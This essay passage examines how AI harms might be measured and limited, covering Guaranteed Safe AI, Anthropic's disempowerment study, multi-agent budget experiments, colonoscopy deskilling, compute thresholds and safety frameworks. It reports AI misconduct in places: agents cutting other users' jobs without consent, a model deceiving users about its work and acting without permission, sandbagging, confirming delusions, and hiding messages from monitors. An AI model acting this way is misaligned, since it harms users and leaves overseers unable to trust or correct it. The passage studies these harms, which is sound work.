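Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that its guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be sound, meaning that all its predictions are true, without being exact. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is true whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49.

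Let *R*(*a*) be the set of outcomes that could really follow from an action *a*, and *M*(*a*) the set that the model allows. The model is a sound overapproximation, in her sense, if *M*(*a*) contains every outcome in *R*(*a*). If the verifier then shows that every outcome in *M*(*a*) is acceptable, every real outcome is acceptable too. This guarantee can hold even if the model includes disasters that could never happen. The only drawback is that the verifier rejects some harmless actions.

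Ammann gives the same answer about starting data. A model needs exact data to predict exact values, but it can often start from ranges if it only has to predict that a variable will stay below some value, as in pressure protection.

Another of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its designers could not easily model the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, so they approximated it with three extra springs, which worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that it can be sound. Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified error bound, and would rely on monitoring and a backup controller.

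Ammann answers Dickson more directly with the example of a virus. She argues that to guarantee a virus will not infect people, it is enough to show that it cannot get into their cells, even though predicting how often a particular person will cough after an infection might take an impossible amount of data and computation. Researchers would pair each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and model each pair on a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, that would mean 30,000 small calculations instead of one simulation of a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Ammann accepts this drawback and admits that the wider system of biological defence she would build on the test is beyond current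 capabilities.

She thinks the method suits fields with solid scientific foundations and no dominant chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless there are so many of them that their differences average out. She does not consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is so open-ended that a formal specification of safety seems intractable.

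### What the reply saves

Ammann's reply shows that a guarantee does not need an exact model and complete data. Engineers can protect a reactor core, for example, with a few measurements of temperature, pressure and power. For the virus, she asks about entry into a cell instead of illness, much as nuclear regulators ask whether the barriers hold instead of how radiation would injure the public.

A cautious model can still be unsound. Herpes simplex virus normally needs several of its proteins to act together to enter a cell, so a test that checks them one at a time might pass it. Dickson also points out that someone could insert a harmful DNA sequence directly into a cell's genes, without using a virus. The test covers one route to harm, and biologists would have to identify the others.

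Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, suggested in a comment on Ammann's reply that a DNA synthesiser should make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The board would judge the sequences beforehand, so the machine would only have to match them against a list, which is easy. Restricting a chatbot to a list of approved answers would similarly remove many dangers, but the list could well include the paracetamol sentence, because it is correct for most adults.

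For people in general, Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same kind of caution. Instead of predicting what a person will do, the world model would contain a set of things the person might do, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for every one of them. The trouble is how little this would leave for a chatbot to say. If *C* is the set of contexts in which a text may arrive, a cautious specification permits only the texts in

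*A*(*C*) = {*t* : *H*(*t*, *c*) = 0 for every *c* in *C*}.

Adding a context to *C* can remove texts from *A*(*C*) but never add any. If *C* contains every possible reader, the paracetamol sentence is excluded because of the toddler, and a refusal to answer is excluded because some reader urgently needs the information. *A*(*C*) may well be empty, and a specification that rules out every response, including silence, cannot be enforced.

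One commenter asked Ammann for a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another thought she had implied one in her proposal for preventing an AI from hiding messages in its answers. She would require a proof that each answer is the only correct one, so the AI could only give that answer or decline, and its choice would convey at most one bit. The commenter took this to imply that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits. Bits are easy to count, but the count does not measure the harm a message's meaning can do. The answer to "Can I give my toddler two of these tablets?" is a single bit, and the wrong answer could kill the child. Ammann's proof of correctness would have to prevent that error, which would require facts about the child.

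Ammann's reply did not persuade Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original proposal. Hatfield-Dodds had already argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the method shifts the problem to whether the world model matches the world. In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood fields when asked whether the method is feasible, but to the dangers of current and near-future AI when asked why it is important. The complaint is fair for semantic harm, since Ammann herself excludes chatbots, but less fair to her plans for infrastructure. Proofs about the software that runs a power grid could protect the grid from attack by any AI system, including one whose behaviour nobody can specify.

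The remaining option is to make *C* smaller. If a hospital's dosing assistant serves only adult patients whose weight, liver function and other medicines are on record, the paracetamol sentence becomes permissible for most of them, and the assistant can check the dose against a limit. Ammann hopes to recover some generality by building many narrow applications like this, each with its own model and specification. But a public chatbot often has to answer before anyone has established which context it is in.

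## Harms that are spread across many people or arrive late

Suppose a navigation app tells ten thousand drivers about a quick side street around a traffic jam. The advice would be right for any one driver, but together they block the street. An AI system could cause this kind of harm even if it knew the context of every conversation. Social harm arises from many interactions together and may not be visible in any single one. Delayed harm appears only when it is too late to stop the act that caused it.

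Harm spread across many people casts doubt on the condition that a few variables track the hazard, because a device that checks one interaction at a time does not measure the total harm. If each of *N* interactions does at most a small harm *h*, the total can still reach *Nh*, or more if the interactions make each other worse. The failure threshold is also hard to find, because nobody can test a society to failure as Airbus did with a tail fin. Delayed harm affects the other two conditions, timely measurement and a safe response. By the time the harm appears, it is too late for protection, and stopping the cause may not undo the damage.

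Protection can work even when a harm arrives late. Radiation can cause cancer decades after exposure, but employers can measure and limit the dose when the exposure happens. Protection against a delayed harm from AI would need a similar variable that can be measured early and has a known link to the harm.

### Counting conversations that could do harm

The largest attempt to measure a harm of this kind is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which comes mainly from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. The paper analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It considers a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

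A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did afterwards. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in a summary of the research:

| Type of potential | What counts as severe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms delusional beliefs or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
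| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, removed conversations with little relevance, such as technical questions, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a separate trial on 5,000 conversations, the small model removed about 12 percent of those that the full classification rated moderate or severe for at least one type of distortion.

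To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for types of distortion and four for factors that might make distortion worse, such as emotional attachment to Claude. Opus gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because, on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level unless the right answer was "severe".

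False alarms also matter more when cases are rare. The study found roughly 1,140 conversations with severe reality distortion potential. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to one in 150 of the roughly 110,000 conversations it rated, about 730 of the 1,140 would be false alarms, and a check of 50 conversations could easily miss such a small error rate. Sharma and colleagues accept that their classifiers are imperfect and offer the rates as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

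Even a low rate can affect many people. At this rate, about 76,000 of every 100 million daily conversations would have severe reality distortion potential. The rate also depends heavily on the topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. The overall rate would therefore fall if programmers used Claude more, even if conversations about relationships became no safer.

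Relying on an AI can create the potential for disempowerment without causing harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health. That position may or may not disempower patients, depending on whether the doctor acts in their interest. Similarly, someone who has Claude write a message to an estranged brother may mean every word of it, and so may not be disempowered.

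The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had acted in a way that did not fit their values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to mention it. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not see someone becoming more dependent over months.

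### When the approval rating rises

The easiest way to measure whether a chatbot is good for people is to count thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this held for all three types of distortion. A company that watched only its approval rating would have counted these among its better conversations. The operators at Three Mile Island were similarly misled when the pressurizer level rose while the reactor was losing water.

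Approval ratings fell below average once users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own. But users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, so for that harm the ratings were misleading even after people had acted. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

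Ratings matter because developers train chatbots partly on what people prefer. The researchers tested a preference model, which predicts how good a reply is and can be used to steer training. They wrote 360 prompts likely to invite disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and picked the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The preference model did not show users' apparent preference for such replies, but using it did little to prevent them.

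In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. The cause could be the models, a change in who uses Claude or leaves ratings, or a growing willingness to discuss personal problems. An operator who sees the pressure rising in a tank knows to open a valve, but this trend doesn't make clear what Anthropic should do. Anthropic also says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. No study has found a rate at which serious damage to society begins, so any limit would be a policy limit, like the one on radiation.

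### A shared budget as a variable

If people's AI agents draw on the same resource, such as a budget, a single meter can track the total. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated four such situations. Researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units in which AI companies measure text. Programmers shared the equipment that tests new code before a release, patients shared the calendar of a fully booked clinic, and groups of people shared a food order or a booking. In each situation, the study compared one agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other.

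The teams did worse in all four. These are the results for the model Claude Opus 5 in three of them:

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Code-testing equipment | Value of code released, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with patients' details spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

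In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as for only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams.

The token budget is a single number that anyone can read at any moment, and work is known to stop when it reaches zero. A cap on it would reliably prevent overuse, but the teams failed in other ways. When teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 to 10 percent. Larger teams also used more of the budget on jobs they never finished.

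Two teams could therefore end the night with the same number of tokens left, even if one had completed the most urgent jobs and the other almost nothing. Paliskara and colleagues could detect this failure by calculating the value of the finished work, because they had assigned a value to every job. A real laboratory would seldom have such values. Even this measure missed one kind of harm. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, and runs in which they did this usually scored higher.

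Watching each agent would not solve the problem. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which each of nine agents in a group made a request, and the group could complete up to eight jobs. In some groups, the prompts gave all nine agents the same number, and in others each agent received a different number. Both arrangements used the same complete set of prompts, divided differently among the groups. With a model called Sol, 160 of 216 requests went to one resource when the numbers were the same and 158 when they were different, so someone who inspected the agents one by one, without knowing their groups, would have found almost no difference. Yet none of the 24 groups with a common number completed all eight jobs, while nine of the 24 groups with different numbers did.

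Some of these failures had simple remedies. In the group orders and bookings, the special request nearly always reached the agent that confirmed the purchase, but often too late for that agent to take it into account. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. The request survived in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the check. The check is an interlock, and it doesn't need to interpret the messages to work. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions made the Opus 5 teams more successful than the single agent. Such remedies depend on someone controlling the platform or the agents' instructions, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody may have that control when systems of agents arise on their own.

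### The endoscopists' detection rate

In medicine, researchers already had a good variable for one delayed harm. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so the rate gives early information about that harm.

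Four Polish centres began using AI that marks suspected growths on the screen in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, all by the same 19 experienced doctors. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

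With the AI on, the rate was 25.3 percent. A hospital that compared only its current examinations would have concluded that AI helped, because doctors found more with it than without it, even though they had found at least as much unaided before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI if the doctors in the comparison group had already become less attentive.

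The study was not randomised, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could explain the drop. Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. The largest falls came at the centres with the highest starting rates, so they may partly be chance highs returning to normal. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

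A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
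|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of a detection afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. The studies used different AI systems and measures, and the Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians used it for one continuous period. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and two Polish colleagues have described the Polish study as hypothesis-generating. It is reasonable to suspect a loss of skill, but researchers have not established one.

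If the loss of skill is real, a hospital that tracks the detection rate would notice it late. The hospital would need about 820 examinations before the change and 820 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, by the usual statistical standard. The Polish doctors averaged 42 unaided examinations each in the first three months. At that pace, they could together complete 820 in about three months, but one doctor would need about five years. The rate also falls only once a doctor has begun to miss growths. Eye movements might give an earlier sign, since Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on. Nobody has established how large a change in eye movements leads to a loss of skill, so this possible variable has no known threshold.

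### Gradual disempowerment

A similar loss could affect whole societies. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, creators, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs, and people have less leverage over them. The losses could reinforce each other, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence politics.

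*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with states that live on oil revenue and depend little on taxing their citizens' work. It describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries better illustrate how people can be fairly prosperous and still have little say in government, so income alone would be a poor measure of disempowerment.

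Kulveit and colleagues propose developing measures of human disempowerment in business, culture and politics, according to The Decoder's *Study warns creeping AI development could lead to our gradual disempowerment*. An obvious economic measure is the share of national income that goes to wages. But that share could fall because of ordinary automation or weaker trade unions, and it might stay high while AI made the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also list finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as a research priority, so by their own account these are still unknown.

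*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence as a number from 0 to 1, a conceptual shorthand that depends on how the assessor chooses to judge it. A low number would not by itself show permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Because that condition concerns the future, no measurement taken today can settle it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human influence may decline so subtly that people notice only after they have given up their authority. It suggests long-term studies and statistical forecasting, but also calls for a clearer definition of what they should measure.

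Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People have resisted past technologies, organised against them and changed how societies used them. Jedlička expects major conflict over AI, perhaps set off by the expectation alone of more powerful systems, and thinks trends could reverse or break abruptly. Kulveit's scenario seems much less likely if people fight back while they still can.

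A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *x* be the share of their influence that people have lost, from 0 to 1. Suppose that losses feed further losses at a rate *g*, and that resistance reverses them at a rate *c* when people still have all their influence. As they lose influence, their resistance weakens in proportion. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*[*g* − *c*(1 − *x*)].

If *c* is greater than *g*, there is a tipping point at *x* = 1 − *g*/*c*. Society recovers from a loss smaller than this, but a larger loss keeps growing. With *g* at 3 percent a year, the tipping point is a loss of 50 percent if *c* is 6 percent a year, and 25 percent if *c* is 4 percent. If *c* is 3 percent or less, even a small loss grows. Nobody has measured either rate for a real society. The equation is also smooth, so it leaves out the sudden breaks that Jedlička expects.

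The model also shows how a society could cross a dangerous threshold unnoticed. With *c* at 4 percent, a society that has lost 30 percent of its influence is already past the tipping point, yet it loses only another 0.06 percentage points in the following year. No social survey is precise enough to detect that. Publishing an indicator could also change the outcome, unlike reading the gauge on an air tank. Jedlička gives the example of customers who believe a bank is failing and bring it down by withdrawing their money. A report that people were losing control to AI might provoke resistance that restores their control, or convince them that resistance is pointless.

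### What the response would be

When the valve on compressor 16 has let out enough air, it closes, leaving the tank as sound as before. Switching off an AI system does not restore a lost skill. In the Polish study, the AI was already off in the examinations where doctors found fewer adenomas. If those doctors had lost skill, switching the AI off everywhere would have left every patient with a less capable doctor.

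A hospital would have to protect doctors' skill before it fades. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI disabled and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. This is more like periodically inspecting a pressure vessel than fitting a relief valve. Patients examined during practice may miss a benefit from the AI, but the practice keeps doctors able to work without it.

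Withdrawing a chatbot can be dangerous. Anthropic found severe dependence on Claude in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. Sharma and colleagues describe users in suicidal crises who refused to contact anyone else, and argue that immediate safety should come before autonomy for people in acute danger. Cutting off such a user could remove their only contact, so a developer would need to help them reach other people first.

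Preventing harm to institutions may require acting while every indicator still looks normal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends passing a tax on AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, because after that they might never pass it. If Jedlička is right about resistance, some early measures will prove unnecessary. But if a civil service waited for clear evidence and left its work to AI for thirty years, it could still switch the AI off quickly, but it might have nobody left who could do the work or train others to do it.

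## Limits on quantities measured outside the model

Since many harms from general AI are hard to measure in time, developers and lawmakers have looked for other things to limit. The candidates are the computation used to train a model, its test scores, the physical resources it can use, and the tasks people may give it. Checking these doesn't require looking inside the model, but they meet the four conditions to very different degrees.

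| Limit on | Do a few variables track the harm? | Timely measurement? | Known failure threshold? | Safe response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Yes, even before training | No | Yes, not training the model |
| Test scores | Partly | Only when someone runs the tests | Rarely | Yes, before release |
| Physical resources | Yes, if the harm needs the resource | Yes | Often | Usually |
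| Permitted uses | Yes, if the use is narrow enough | Yes, if software can recognise the boundary | In some fields | Yes, if someone can take over |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A language model consists mainly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. For each token of text, a typical model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to change the parameters. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the total is roughly

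*C* = 6*ND*.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An inspector could check that figure against the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each running at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would need about 69 days.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB-53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The model in the example would be well over the European threshold but at only a quarter of the American one.

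Developers that cross these thresholds take on legal duties, such as assessing the model's risks or publishing a safety framework that describes how they will manage those risks, but they do not have to stop training. Lawmakers therefore use compute mainly to decide which developers have to do safety work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on the legal compute thresholds, but the company's voluntary rules for severe risks do not.

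Compute suits this purpose because it gives the earliest warning of any variable in the table. A developer knows roughly what the total will be before training starts, when there is no model to do harm and the developer can still decide not to go ahead.

Compute is a poor measure of the hazard itself. Suppose the developer of the example model trains it to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and someone with a copy then fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens to make it comply. The fine-tuning takes 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations by the same formula. This increases the model's total training compute by only half a millionth but makes the model far more useful to a criminal.

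The compute needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek is believed to have matched leading models with much less compute, perhaps because trade restrictions limited its access to chips. If training became twice as efficient every year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take less than 10<sup>25</sup> after three and a half years. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering their compute thresholds to cover the same ability.

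Nobody has found an amount of compute at which models become dangerous, so the legal thresholds are policy limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such thresholds as often incomplete or dependent on context. European law partly accounts for this by letting developers argue that a model above its threshold poses no systemic risk, and by letting the European Commission designate a model below it as posing such a risk.

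### From a test score to a safeguard

Testing what a model can do gets closer to the hazard. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under it, a developer first sets a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it will accept, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity. The developer then chooses key risk indicators, which are proxies for the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. It also chooses key control indicators, which are proxies for how well the safeguards work, such as how often users get around them.

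When a model's score reaches a danger threshold, its safeguards must meet the standard set for that threshold. If they can't, the developer must halt development until they do. For a given risk tolerance, a higher score requires better safeguards.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, its developer must maintain "security level 3", a standard of protection against theft of the model. Meeting that standard is supposed to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent.

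To see how a developer might get from the score to the safeguard, let *s* be the chance that someone steals the model within a year, and *d* the chance that a stolen copy then causes damage on that scale. The developer needs

*s* × *d* ≤ 1%.

Campos and colleagues give no values for *s* or *d*, so those in the table are invented.

| Score on the hacking test | Chance that a stolen copy causes the damage (*d*) | Highest acceptable chance of theft in a year (*s*) |
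|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 95% | 50% | 2% |

The developer would then look for security measures that keep the chance of theft below the figure in the last column. These measures address only theft, and a paying customer could cause the same damage by misusing the model. Campos and colleagues would have the developer set separate targets for safeguards against misuse.

The values in the middle column are hard to estimate. If experts could say only that *d* is between 2 and 50 percent for a model that scores 60, the acceptable chance of theft could be anywhere from 50 percent down to 2 percent. Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such links between capability and risk are still hard to establish. They suggest asking experts, for example, which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large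 company by 10 percentage points. Such a survey would give the score a meaning outside the test, but that meaning would still rest on the experts' opinions, with no destructive test to check them against.

A pressure gauge reads continuously, but a test score describes a model on the day of the test, with the tools and instructions the testers gave it. In the inequality for a single variable, *S* + *e* + *rT* ≤ *L*, the error *e* now includes any ability the testers failed to bring out, and *rT* includes whatever the model gains before the next test. Campos and colleagues therefore want frequent tests, with testers who try as hard as a real attacker would. Unlike a tank under inspection, a capable model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

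OpenAI applied a pairing of this type to its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

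In September OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity, but limited the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The safeguards had to ensure that the risks were "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI slowed down when its tests gave cause for concern, which is the cautious response to an uncertain result. But the critical level and the standard for safeguards are both defined in words, not numbers, so two careful people could disagree about whether Astra had reached the level or whether the safeguards were good enough.

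### How many companies have set measurable thresholds

Vague thresholds are common in the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from the work of Campos and colleagues. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. On analysing risk and setting thresholds, the range was 5 percent (Cohere) to 28 percent (OpenAI). The criteria closest to envelope protection produced these results:

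| What the framework should contain | Scores of the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| Measurable thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Eight at 10% or below |
| Measurable targets for security against theft | Ten at 0%, Google DeepMind at 50% |
| Measurable targets for safeguards against misuse | None above 10% |
| A risk tolerance that combines severity with probability | None above 10% |
| Reasons to think the paired thresholds keep risk within the tolerance | Six at 10% or below, highest 50% |

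No company had a measurable target for its safeguards, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to get around them below 1 percent. Many frameworks used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for the help a model might give an attacker, without defining how much help is meaningful.

Some AI companies did give numbers. OpenAI set a threshold for AI that speeds up its own development: a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The company xAI aimed to prevent certain kinds of attack from causing more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Those figures specify how severe the harm would be, but not what probability of it xAI would accept.

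A draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, had none. The month before, the company had released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those in the draft. Stelling and colleagues also criticise clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that allow the companies to judge their safeguards by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model without protection, its own would add little risk. That may be true, but a compressor tank's pressure limit does not depend on the pressure at which other owners run similar tanks.

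The grades measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than that. Campos and Papadatos helped write the review, so they were grading companies against their own ideal. Their organisation, SaferAI, had contributed to the framework of G42, the company that came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version they graded. These limits don't explain the lack of measurable thresholds, which readers can check for in the frameworks themselves.

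### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of its results in alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse than its predecessor on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

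*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model had not quite met the bar for safety. The company does not appear to have published that bar as a number. In its public explanation, it compares the model with its predecessor and concludes that the new model wasn't reliable enough.

The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a more capable product because of a test result. Withholding a model is also safe, at least for the public, because nobody outside the company depends on it yet. OpenAI already had a similar check on internal use. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions an alignment evaluation that serves as an interlock because it can block a model before employees use it.

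Outsiders cannot tell how large the margin is, or whether it has changed, unless the pass mark is published. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company strengthened its alignment thresholds during a two-week pause in some of its training, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Readers of this account can't tell how much stricter the new thresholds are, whereas they could compare the old and new pressure limits on a tank.

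Comparing each model only with the one before it can also miss small increases that add up. Suppose testers cannot detect an increase of less than 2 percent in how often a model deceives its users. Ten models in a row could pass the comparison, and the last could deceive users nearly 22 percent more often than the model before the first. A fixed limit on the rate of deception would prevent this, but any particular limit would be hard to justify because the same kind of deception can do different amounts of harm. If an agent falsely reports that it has tested some code, the harm depends on whether the code runs a game or a hospital's infusion pumps.

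### Limits on what a machine can do or consume

Young would use hardware to limit a robot's speed, force and reach. The limits would work like a circuit breaker, which trips at a set current regardless of the software's goal.

Such limits can meet all four conditions when the harm is a blow from a robot arm. The arm's speed and force largely determine the injury. Sensors can read both within milliseconds. Researchers can establish how hard an arm must press before it hurts someone, and engineers can set the limit lower. The response is to stop the motors, and let the arm go slack in case it has pinned someone.

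Other proposals apply to the computers on which AI runs. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have suggested hardware with built-in limits on where and for how long it works. Timing a message can verify the location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a known station within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres from it. Software on the chip can make it seem farther away by delaying the answer, but not closer. The check works only if the chip's identifying key stays secret, since otherwise a different device could answer in its place.

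A reader of Byrnes's essay on high-reliability engineering suggested limiting the computing power and electricity that an AI system can consume. Engineers know a good deal about the machines an AI will run on, even if nobody can predict how it will build a business empire. The same reader proposed a switch, isolated from every network, that could cut the power to a data centre. Engineers could make such a simple switch very reliable, but someone would still need a measurement that shows when to use it. The reader accepted that people might not know in advance when that would be.

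A cap on a resource prevents a harm only if the harm needs more of the resource than the cap allows. To put this exactly, let *q*(*h*) be the smallest amount of the resource with which an AI system could cause harm *h*. A cap of *B* rules out the harm if

*B* < *q*(*h*).

Suppose an AI agent tries to guess the password to an encrypted file, a random string of ten letters and digits. There are about 8.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> possibilities. If one chip can test 10 billion a second, 10,000 chips would find the password in about 70 minutes on average. An agent limited to one chip for one day could test only a thousandth of them, so it would almost certainly fail. The operator would not need to know what the agent was trying to do, or why, for the limit to work.

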